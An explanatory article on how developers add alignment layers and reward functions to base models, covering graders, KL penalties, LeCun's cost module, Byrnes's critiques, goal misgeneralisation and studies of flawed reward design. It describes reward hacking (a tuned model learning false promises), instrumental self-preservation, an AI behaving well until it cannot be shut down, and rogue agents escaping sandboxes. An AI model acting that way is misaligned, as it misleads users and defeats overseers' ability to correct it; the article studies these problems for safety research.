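# Can AI developers correctly build their own reward functions and alignment layers on top of base models?

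## What is a developer adding when it builds on a base model?

A base model is a large AI model that one organisation has trained and that others adapt to their own uses. Training one from scratch takes a great deal of data, hardware and money, so a company that wants an AI system for insurance claims or legal research will usually build on a model someone else made. Such a company is a downstream developer. An alignment layer is anything the developer adds to steer or limit the model, such as further training, written instructions or a filter. The intended objective is what the developer hopes the layer will achieve.

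A developer may receive the base model at an early or late stage of its development. In pretraining, the model's maker trains the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but pretraining does not favour helpful replies over other plausible continuations. A model that has only been pretrained may respond to a customer's complaint with a second complaint, because complaints tend to follow one another on web pages. It may also respond to a request for dangerous instructions by providing them. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026), who built the model-customisation toolkit AlignTune, describe raw pretrained models as often misaligned with helpfulness, safety or a product's requirements, but they offer this as background and do not measure it.

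Most makers therefore train their models further before release, on conversations in which an assistant follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Inkling, which the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026 for others to customise, has evidently had this training, since NVIDIA's *thinkingmachines inkling* page lists a score of 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a test of how well a model resists harmful requests. Researchers often reserve "base model" for the pretrained-only stage, but companies that sell customisation use it for whatever model the customer starts from. That looser sense suits this subject better, as long as one says each time which stage is meant. A developer that starts from a pretrained-only model has to add safe behaviour itself, while one that starts from a safety-trained model inherits that behaviour but can lose it.

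### The four layers

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts paired with the replies it wants, and training adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make each reply more probable, token by token. For example, a row of training data in the format Microsoft (2026) describes for its Foundry platform can contain an instruction to answer accurately, a question about the capital of France, and the reply "Paris". Because the developer conveys what it wants only through these examples, a model trained on careless examples will give careless replies.

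In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a reward function rather than replies for the model to copy. The function turns a piece of behaviour into a number, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. For a language model, the program or model that computes the number is called the grader. In Microsoft's format for this method, the developer puts the word "Paris" in a field separate from the conversation, where the grader can compare it with the model's output. OpenAI's *Graders* guide describes the usual types: an exact match, a measure of similarity to a reference text, a program that the developer writes, and a second language model prompted to act as a judge. A developer can also train a reward model, a network that learns from human or machine preferences between answers how to score them.

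A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation, such as "Reply to the user's question as accurately as possible." It doesn't change the model's weights, and a developer can write or revise one in minutes. It works only because earlier training made the model follow such instructions, so it does little for a model that has only been pretrained. Microsoft advises customers to get the best performance they can from system prompts before fine-tuning.

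A guard model also leaves the main model's weights unchanged. It is a separate classifier that checks the main model's inputs or outputs against a written policy, and the developer's software blocks or reroutes whatever the classifier flags. This keeps some bad answers from reaching the user but does not improve the answers the main model produces.

One product can have all four. Reinforcement training needs the most explanation, because the developer writes only the scoring rule and the training procedure finds behaviour that scores well.

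### One reinforcement step

Suppose a kitchen appliance shop wants a model to answer customer emails. The shop gives refunds for 30 days, and after that it replaces faulty appliances for free under a one-year warranty. In one training prompt, a customer whose kettle broke after five weeks asks for her money back. The model has to write a reply and label the outcome with one word. The shop models its grader on an example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide. Half the score comes from an exact match with the correct label, here "replace", and half from a judge model that rates the reply from 0 to 1. In OpenAI's example, the judge's prompt contains the whole company policy and several graded sample answers, but the shop takes a shortcut and asks its judge only how satisfied the customer would be.

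The step begins with sampling. The training service draws several replies to the same email from the current model; Amazon's cloud business AWS, according to AWS's *RFT* documentation, lets customers choose between 1 and 32. With three, the scores might come out like this (the figures are invented):

| Reply | Label | Judge | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Explains that the refund period is over, offers a free replacement, says how to return the kettle | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 | +0.17 |
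| B. Apologises warmly, says a new kettle is already on its way and promises a £50 voucher; neither is true | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | +0.32 |
| C. Announces curtly that a refund will follow | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.48 |

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method behind Amazon's service, then compares each score with the group's average, which here is 0.68. The update shifts the weights slightly to make replies above the average more probable and replies below it less probable, and the push is stronger the further a score is from the average. Reply C becomes less probable, as the shop would want. But B gets nearly twice the push that A gets, even though its false promise will bring the customer back angry next week. The label check cannot distinguish A from B, and the judge, which has no access to the shop's stock or voucher rules, scores B as the more satisfying answer.

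The service then does the same for each remaining prompt, often going through the whole dataset several times. OpenAI describes the loop as continuing until the model reliably optimises for "your grader's understanding of quality". That description is accurate, and it is a problem for the shop because the grader may reward outputs the shop doesn't want.

If every sampled reply scores zero, or every one gets full marks, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that step. A model that never succeeds at a task therefore cannot acquire the skill this way. Training also reinforces a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning that reaches the same final answer, which is why OpenAI tells developers to make tasks hard to guess.

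### The objective, and what the penalty buys

Written out, the training procedure looks for the weights that maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the developer's dataset $D$, $y$ is a reply, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the grader's score. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, so the first term is the average score. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the new model's replies. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same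 probability, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to replies that were rare under the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

Developers include a penalty for departing from the base model to keep what that model already does well and to limit how far training can exploit a fault in the grader. The penalty does not measure quality, so an unusual reply receives the same penalty whether it is excellent or dishonest.

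In the shop's case, the result depends heavily on $\beta$. If training ran all the way to the optimum, the probability of each reply would be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Say the starting model writes A ten times as often as B, and B's reward is 0.15 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, that lead multiplies B's odds against A by $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5, and the model still writes A more than twice as often as B. With $\beta=0.01$, the factor is $e^{15}$, over three million, and the model would almost never write A. Amazon's customers can set the penalty's weight anywhere from 0 to 0.1, or switch the penalty off. Real runs stop short of the optimum and GRPO usually rescales the scores, so a given $\beta$ will not have exactly this effect on a live service. But a smaller $\beta$ still makes a small misranking matter more.

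### What "right" means

Whether the developer built its layer correctly depends on which of three things one tests: ranking, behavior in new situations, or side effects.

The ranking test asks whether the reward puts behaviour in the order in which the developer would put it. The shop fails this before training starts, and could have found out cheaply: OpenAI advises developers to take answers whose order their experts already know and to confirm that the grader's scores fall in the same order. Many failures of ranking are duller than a false promise. An exact-match grader marks a model down for writing 1 where the reference has 1.0. If the grader points to a data field under the wrong name, Microsoft warns, the job may fail silently or score incorrectly. (A system prompt or a guard model has no reward to check, and there the question becomes whether the written instruction or policy says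 what the developer means.)

A model passes the test of new situations if it behaves as intended on inputs unlike those in training. Suppose the shop repairs its grader so that it ranks every reply to every training email correctly. The model may still have learned a narrower habit than the shop intended, such as offering a replacement whenever an appliance is faulty. That habit will fail when a customer writes that her kettle gave her an electric shock.

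The side-effects test is whether the rest of the model's behaviour is still acceptable. The shop cares about emails, so it will probably test those. But training changed weights that the model uses for everything, so the model might now flatter people more or comply with dangerous requests that the base model refused, and the shop's score wouldn't measure either change.

Reward hacking is behaviour, like reply B, that raises the reward without serving the intended objective. OpenAI suggests that a model may be reward hacking if it scores well with the grader but badly with human experts.

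The vendors disagree on which tasks suit the method. OpenAI's guide presents it as a way to align a model with "nuanced objectives like style, safety, or domain accuracy". AWS recommends an AI judge for subjective criteria such as helpfulness, safety and tone. Microsoft tells customers not to use reinforcement training for style or tone, and to prefer prompts or supervised examples. OpenAI's guide also says the method works best where qualified experts working independently reach the same answer. Experts often won't agree about tone, so this condition seems to support Microsoft's advice.

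### Who builds these layers in late 2026

For nearly three years, OpenAI offered one of the easiest ways to build on an existing model. It opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI is now closing it to customers in stages, which are listed on its deprecations page. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run fine-tuning have been unable to start. Since 2 July, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have also been unable to fine-tune. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to create new training jobs.

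Fine-tuned models run only until OpenAI retires the model underneath, which for many will be soon. In October 2026 OpenAI gave notice that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions will shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. A customer that tuned GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day would have about a week of ordinary use from it, unless it could arrange dedicated capacity. Customers who used reinforcement fine-tuning probably lost their models sooner. OpenAI's guide lists only o4-mini as supporting the method, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, as it stood in August, set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned version. OpenAI's own reinforcement service therefore probably ended that day, though OpenAI does not say so outright.

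Other suppliers expanded their fine-tuning services over the same period. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Foundry, said in February that hundreds of customers were using fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and offered existing customers more time to train them. In May it moved reinforcement training of GPT-5 out of preview, though customers must still apply for access (Microsoft, 2026).

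AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025) claimed average accuracy gains of 66% over base models. This is Amazon's own figure, and it measures accuracy on the customer's task, not side effects. Two months later, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) extended the service to models whose weights anyone can download. Customers define the reward with rules, an AI judge or their own code. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists the available models as Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B.

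Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has made customisation its main business. It is betting that firms care less about having the smartest general model than about having one they can customise, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company concedes that its model Inkling is not the strongest available and recommends it as a base for customisation on Tinker, its training service. It opened Tinker to everyone and added Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, according to its *Tinker* announcement. Inkling 2 Small followed in November 2026, at first only through Tinker. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* quotes the company's plan to release the weights once outside safety testing was complete.

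Developers who build on base models range from companies with research staff, such as Cursor, which trains its Composer coding models on its own rewards, to a single programmer with a toolkit. One such toolkit, AlignTune, comes with 43 ready-made reward functions, including "medical_accuracy" and "legal_compliance". One of its worked examples combines rewards for length, sentiment and safety in a few lines of code, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The programmer still has to choose the weights, including whether length should count as much as safety.

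Fine-tuning may not even require a human programmer. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Thinking Machines demonstration in which Inkling 2 Small wrote the evaluations, prepared the data, compared training plans and fine-tuned a small Qwen model in 4 hours and 17 minutes, for $426. The company says prediction error on unseen data fell by about 15%. This is some evidence about performance in new situations, but it covers one narrow measure and comes from the seller. The demonstration provides no evidence about side effects.

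## Can a capable model be given its goals separately?

A developer who adds a reward to someone else's model assumes that a model's capabilities are at least partly separate from its goals. Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the neuroscience company Numenta, defends a strong version of this idea in his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He argues that intelligence resides in the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, which learns a model of the world but has no drives of its own, and that hunger and fear come from older regions. For example, when an animal is hungry, the neocortex might supply two routes to food, and the older regions would rule out the one that passes through an area where tigers live.

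Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which can show how to reach a place but gives nobody a reason to go there. Engineers who copied only the neocortex would have to add motives deliberately, and he sees no reason they would add one that made a machine ignore later orders. He also expects them to build in safety features, like the automatic brake that overrides a driver who is about to hit something.

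Steven Byrnes, who researches the motives of brain-like AI, accepts much of this picture. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes his theory that the brain has a learning part and a mostly hardwired part that steers it. But he objects to Hawkins that somebody has to write the part that vetoes plans. That part can't be a second intelligence with a full understanding of the world, because then it would need motives too. So a fairly simple program has to judge the plans of a learner that knows far more than the program does.

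Hawkins gives the example of robots sent to build a base on Mars. A robot may need a lubricant for a gear in an oxygen machine, but the judging program has no built-in concept of lubricants. It has to learn that finding one is good by working backwards from a finished base. Mistakes can therefore occur both when an engineer scores the finished base and when the program estimates how much each step towards it is worth.

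In the Numenta forum thread *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, one reader told Byrnes to study the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The reader wrote that these structures do the judging and that the reward and punishment signals feeding them are the real source of motivation. Even if that is right, an engineer still has to decide what triggers those signals.

### LeCun's design, part by part

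Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, turned a similar idea into an engineering plan in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the plan's six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the surroundings from sensor data. The world model predicts how that state would change after a given action, and the actor proposes sequences of actions. The cost module gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun calls discomfort. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

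The cost module has two components. The intrinsic cost is fixed in advance, and training cannot alter it. The critic is trainable and predicts the intrinsic cost that will arrive later, which matters because a planner can simulate only so far ahead. In simplified form, the actor looks for the actions that solve

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\mathrm{IC}(s_t)+\mathrm{TC}(s_t)\big],\qquad s_{t+1}=W(s_t,a_t)$$

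Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is an action and $W$ is the world model. $\mathrm{IC}$ is the intrinsic cost and $\mathrm{TC}$ is the trainable critic's estimate. The system carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry boxes to a van. Its cost falls as the box gets nearer the van and jumps if the robot comes within a metre of a person. The world model predicts that the shortest route passes within a metre of a worker, so that route has a high cost and the actor takes a longer one. The cost term for getting too close to people is a guardrail, a constraint that applies whatever the task is. If the owner later wants boxes moved from the van to the shelves, she changes the task term and leaves the guardrail and the world model alone.

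LeCun considers giving a planner an explicit cost function safer than tuning a language model on examples. In a conversation with a Google executive, published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he points out that experts can write answers to common questions but not to all questions, and that a tuned model may produce nonsense when asked one they didn't cover. A planner with an explicit cost function can evaluate situations it has never encountered. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which he calls for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", without relying on fine-tuning. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the remaining risk to that of air travel, which careful engineering and regulation keep low.

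LeCun still holds this position. In April he said that agents that cannot predict the results of their actions might be dangerous, and his remedy is a world model (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In October he blamed recent cases of rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them (Constantin, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, 2026). Later that month in Seoul, he said that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risk, according to a Chinese financial news report (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制*, 2026).

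A leak explains how an agent got out, but not why its training led it to try. In LeCun's design, the cost module has to address the second problem, so the safety of the whole system depends on what engineers put in that module.

### Writing the cost

Meta AI's summary calls training the world model arguably the main challenge for AI in the coming decades. It mentions the critic, the configurator and the memory as parts still to be defined, but not the intrinsic cost. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, thinks the project should stop until somebody solves the intrinsic cost. He found only a few specific passages about it in LeCun's paper. They suggest terms for pain, hunger and curiosity, for human company and praise, and for discomfort at human suffering.

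Some of those terms make the system harder to control. A robot that is heavily penalized when its battery runs down has a reason to secure its own power supply, since people might decline to recharge it. Removing hunger from the list would not help much because of what researchers call instrumental convergence: almost any goal gives a capable planner reasons to keep running, gather resources and prevent changes to the goal. Byrnes gives the example of designing a better solar cell, a goal that sounds harmless but has this problem.

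The social terms are supposed to have the opposite effect, but LeCun doesn't explain in the paper how to program them, so Byrnes reconstructs a method and admits he is guessing at what LeCun had in mind. In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether nearby humans are joyful, praising the robot, or in pain. Engineers train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. Such a network might give nearly perfect scores to a scene of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking the robot for keeping the drips running.

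The mechanism behind this lurid example is ordinary. The warehouse guardrail depends on detecting people, and every detector misses some. If it misses a worker crouching behind a pallet, the route past him scores too well, and a planner that compares thousands of routes for the best score will tend to pick routes like that one. The critic has the same weakness, because it learned from past situations and the planner may consider plans unlike any of them. Search therefore selects for these errors rather than encountering them at random.

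One commenter replied that the intrinsic cost would take the world model's internal description of a scene as input, rather than raw video. Byrnes conceded that this might make the rating network more reliable, but objected that the world model keeps learning, so its internal descriptions change while the intrinsic cost has to stay fixed. A number that meant "person nearby" last year may mean something else now. Another commenter suggested treating "fixed" as "revised slowly, under supervision". That seems sensible, but it gives up the protection against tampering that LeCun wanted from a cost nobody can change.

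Byrnes agrees with both men about separability itself. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. The same algorithm becomes superb at Othello if it is rewarded for winning, or superb at losing if the plus and minus signs in the reward are swapped. One line of code can set the goal because the rules of Othello define winning exactly.

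No such rule defines honesty. Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying, which sounds like a good idea, is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds like a bad one, because the program can only punish the lies it detects. The appliance shop's grader in the previous section combined both kinds of goal, with a label check that had a definite right answer and a satisfaction score that didn't.

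Byrnes thinks suitable reward functions probably exist. In the companion piece *Reward Function Design*, he treats human social instincts as apparent proof, since something in the brain makes most people care about one another at least some of the time, but he says nobody knows how to specify that mechanism. His case against LeCun's particular design is untested because nobody has built a capable enough version, and his reconstruction of the social terms may not be what LeCun would build. But LeCun's side has no such test either, and it carries more of the burden of proof because the claim that the design is safe needs an actual cost function behind it.

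### From the reward to the learned goal

So far both sides have assumed that a system pursues the reward or cost its builders write. This is close to true for LeCun's planner, because it calculates the cost of each option before acting. But a language model trained with reinforcement learning need not calculate any reward when it answers a customer, and the grader is usually absent after training.

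In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner's central argument was that a reward strengthens whatever computation in the network produced the rewarded behaviour, rather than placing a desire for reward in the model. When the shop's grader gave full marks to the reply with the false voucher, the update made similar replies more likely. The model may have learned to promise vouchers, to write warmly, or to work out what a judge would like. Any of these would score well on the training emails, but they would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

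This is partly good news for developers, since a model trained on a flawed reward may not exploit the flaw as far as it could. But it also means that a correct reward doesn't guarantee that the model will pursue the intended goal. In goal misgeneralisation, a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) gives the standard demonstration. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved it, the agents still cleared obstacles and avoided enemies, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same score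 on every training level, so the reward did not favor learning one goal over the other. The agents failed this way less often when some training levels had the coin elsewhere.

The CoinRun agents were small networks that learned from scratch, so we can't infer much from their failure rate about how often a tuned language model would fail. But the reason for the failure does carry over, and it matters when a reward has several parts. Suppose the shop adds a penalty for any reply that fails to warn a customer after an electric shock. If no training email mentions a shock, the penalty is zero for every reply, and training proceeds exactly as if the shop had never added it. Byrnes (2026) makes the same point about more autonomous agents in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, arguing that a part of the reward that has never come into play has no influence on what the agent currently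 aims at.

Byrnes doesn't think objections like Turner's rescue reward training. He grants that these methods never optimise the reward perfectly, but argues that an agent that has learned something other than its exact reward has not necessarily learned to care about people. He also expects the errors to go mostly in one direction. If a supervisor's smile triggers the reward, he thinks an agent is more likely to end up aiming for smiles than for kindness, because a smile is an easier concept to learn, comes closer in time to the reward, and matches it more exactly. Byrnes supports this prediction about powerful future agents with reasoning rather than measurements.

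### What the base model brings along

AlphaZero's goal can be changed cleanly because the learner starts with no skills or habits, but a downstream developer always starts with a model that already has both. In the discussion under his 2023 post, Byrnes says he can assume that the systems he studies hold their world model in one part of memory and their values in another. A language model has no such division, so the weights that store its knowledge of refund law also determine how readily it flatters a customer.

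In the shop example with $\beta=0.1$, the base model's ten-to-one preference for the honest reply outweighed the grader's error. If the shop had chosen a base model that wrote the honest reply only twice as often as the false promise, the same grader, data and settings would have produced a model that wrote the false promise more than twice as often as the honest reply.

| | Honest to false before tuning | Honest to false at the optimum |
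|---|---|---|
| First base model | 10 to 1 | about 2.2 to 1 |
| Second base model | 2 to 1 | about 0.45 to 1 |

The numbers are invented, but a reward that worked on one base model is not guaranteed to work on the next. A base model's leanings can also enter through the judge that scores the replies, which is itself a language model with its own pretraining. Developers commonly build reward models by further training an existing language model.

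A commenter under Byrnes's 2025 post described the relation between the two stages well. Pretraining supplies a range of potential behaviour, the commenter wrote, and reward training then selects from it. On that view a goal is never quite attached to a capable model. The developer picks among tendencies that are already there, and the commenter adds that what gets picked is behaviour, with any goals only weakly implied. (Training on a narrow flawed task can bring out tendencies far from the task, as a later section describes.)

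### Stating the goal in words

Pretraining also gives the optimists their best argument. People's writing is full of explanations of what they want, so a language model learns a great deal about it. A developer can write "never promise a refund the policy doesn't allow" and expect the model to apply it to cases that nobody listed. If some replies are wrong, the developer can read them, rewrite the sentence and try again. Neither the engineers in Hawkins's book nor the ones who would fill LeCun's cost module start with a model that has already learned so much about what people want.

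Byrnes usually answers the first half by saying that a reward must ultimately be computer code, and that computers follow the code whatever its author meant. This is true of today's graders, but it is less of a problem than it sounds, because the shop's code can call a judge model and give it the company policy in plain English. Very little of the goal is then in the code, and most of the goal is in the policy and how the judge interprets it.

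That moves the difficulty to the judge. Byrnes imagines paying a resourceful person for years to get the highest possible marks from a language-model judge, and he expects her to develop a polished technique for tricking it. The risk depends heavily on the amount of pressure. A few hundred training updates on customer emails, with a penalty for moving away from the base model, apply much less pressure than years of determined effort.

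A model that understands what someone means also may not act on it. The shop's model could probably explain why a false promise of a voucher is bad for the shop. But if the judge rewards the promise, training makes it more probable, because the update does not use the model's explanation.

Byrnes thinks his argument mostly does not apply to current language models. In his view, they choose their actions mainly by imitating human-written text and less through reinforcement learning, so they pick up ordinary human behavior along with human knowledge. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) began with an interviewer's surprise that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become so capable while remaining friendly and open to correction. One user's impression is weak evidence, but it fits what Byrnes says about imitation. His argument therefore applies less to a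 developer who lightly tunes such a model than to one who trains it heavily on rewards over long tasks, where imitation matters less.

Fixing a reward after it fails has limits too. Byrnes accepts that researchers have long repaired faulty rewards by patching one exploit after another. In his example, a program that evolved to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board won by requesting moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. That was easy to fix because the failure was obvious and harmless, and the programmer could step in afterward. A shop that reads its model's emails is in much the same position, but a company whose agent moves money or changes medical records may not be, since one failure could do lasting damage before anyone rewrites the instruction.

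### What experiments can settle

Developers can test several of these disagreements with modest resources. A developer can find out what a model has learned from a reward by separating two things that always went together in training, as Langosco and colleagues did. For example, the shop could write test emails where the reply the customer would like best is clearly against policy. It could measure the base model's influence by tuning two base models with the same data and grader and comparing the results. Finding out which part of pretraining caused a difference takes more resources, because someone has to pretrain two models that differ only in that part.

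The shop can also test the claim about understanding by asking the tuned model whether a reply serves the shop's purpose, and separately checking whether the model writes that reply. If the model classifies false promises as wrong when asked but makes them when answering customers, stating the goal more clearly will not be enough, and the shop has to change what it rewards.

An engineer could test even LeCun's guardrails on a modest scale by giving a small simulated robot more and more time to plan, keeping the cost function unchanged, and counting how often the robot comes too close to people. If near misses rise while the calculated cost falls, the planner is exploiting errors in the detector or the critic. If both fall, that particular cost function has remained reliable at that level of search.

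The dispute over systems much more capable than their supervisors is harder to test. Byrnes predicts that such a system, if it had the wrong goal, would foresee that people might shut it down and would behave well until they no longer could. LeCun predicts that good engineering would prevent the problem. Both would expect a long run of good behaviour in trials, so observing one would not show which of them is right. Researchers might be able to settle the dispute if they could identify the model's goal from its internals. Byrnes notes in a footnote to his reply to LeCun that sufficiently good tools for interpreting the critic would let engineers compare its aims directly with their own, without first needing a perfect cost function.

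## How often do experts write the wrong reward function?

The appliance shop made an elementary mistake by asking its judge model only how satisfied the customer would be. Two overlapping research teams have measured how often trained people make such mistakes, though they studied simulated agents and cars rather than language models. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports the more direct test.

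Of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners asked how they had designed their latest reward function, 92% had used trial and error. A designer who works this way writes a reward function, trains an agent on it, watches what the agent does, then adjusts the reward and trains again. Designers often want to speed up learning for an agent that rarely succeeds at first, so they add points for steps that seem to lead to success. This is called reward shaping.

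An agent may collect the extra points instead of finishing the task. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of a grid with a goal square. If the designer gives +1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for any other step, an agent can earn more by stepping back and forth forever than by arriving. A reward of −1 per step until arrival doesn't have this flaw, because the shortest route then earns the highest total.

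### A task with one right answer

Booth and colleagues needed a task so simple that nobody could dispute the correct reward, so they used Hungry Thirsty. In it, an agent moves around a small walled grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each round lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It cannot eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The goal is to be hungry for as few steps as possible.

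The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. The goal translates directly into a reward of 1 for each step when the agent is fed and 0 for each step when it is hungry, whether or not it is thirsty.

Before studying people, the researchers tested 5,196 reward functions, each a set of four numbers, after excluding some that were plainly wrong. They trained ten agents on each with a simple learning algorithm and ranked the reward functions by how long the agents stayed fed over all of training. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked the reward functions again. The rankings barely agreed, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

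One of those settings was the discount factor, which sets how much a later reward counts now. With a factor of 0.99, a meal ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value. With a factor of 0.5, it keeps about a thousandth, so the agent has almost no reason to walk there unless it also gets some reward on the way. Four numbers that work well with one factor can therefore fail with the other on the same task.

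The researchers call this overfitting, meaning that the reward suits one learner rather than the task. They found it again when they trained four algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. These low figures may overstate the problem for a sound reward, since the ranking counts speed of learning and many of the 5,196 rewards may never have expressed the task. For two of the four algorithms, the plain reward for being fed did best.

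### What thirty participants wrote

Thirty people from four American research universities then had an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates, so "expert" here means someone trained in the subject, but not necessarily someone who does this for a living. Each received $40, and the top ten received another $10.

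The researchers judged each submitted reward by calculating the best behaviour under it, so a slow or unlucky learner could not make a good reward look bad. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. The other 16, or 53%, did not encode the task. Failures were more common on the larger grid. Eight of the first 12 participants failed on a six-by-six grid, and eight of the remaining 18 failed after the researchers shrank it to four by four.

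Any participant could have submitted the plain reward, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. But 97% shaped their rewards anyway.

The study's other headline figure, that 68% overfit their rewards, is weaker evidence. It covers the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. The researchers counted a participant as overfitting if, with any one of three standard algorithms, an earlier reward beat the final one by an average of four fed steps per 200-step round over 5,000 rounds. Participants tried about four rewards each, so with three algorithms there were many chances to find such a gap. Fifteen of the 22 met this low threshold, some by a wide margin. With one of the algorithms, one participant's earlier reward kept the agent fed for about 28 steps a round, while the submitted reward kept it fed for about one step in every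 five rounds.

### Judging moments instead of totals

The participants thought aloud as they worked. Most (83%) ranked the four states from worst to best and gave each a number to match its rank, which may explain the wrong reward functions. For example, Participant 25 reasoned that being hungry and thirsty is worst, being fed and not thirsty is best, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger.

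| State of the agent | Plain reward | Participant 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

Each reward value is sensible for a single step, but the algorithm maximises the sum over all steps. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, as in the worst layout of the small grid. If the agent walks to the food, eats for ten steps, becomes thirsty and walks back, its total reward is roughly $9\times0.3+10\times1-9\times1=3.7$. If it spends the same 28 steps drinking, the total is about $28\times0.3=8.4$, so the best behaviour under this reward is to stay at the water and never eat.

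Only 30% of participants remarked that rewards accumulate, and understanding this didn't always save them. Participant 23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to collect points at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward that Booth and colleagues report for this participant gives 0.5 in exactly that state, and with food and water far apart it has exactly that effect. (Researchers have since used the same world to test a tool for choosing rewards, in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025); a later section covers such tools.)

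### Published rewards for self-driving cars

One toy task is not enough to estimate how often experts write the wrong reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, mostly with help from the people who wrote them. The researchers in those papers had chosen their reward functions at their own pace, for a task people care about, and had published them.

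Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping, such as points for overtaking or penalties for changing lanes. Overtaking and staying in lane often go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Some shaping methods provably leave the best behaviour unchanged. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely had this guarantee, so all eight count as unsafe by the team's standard.

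The team then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher score.

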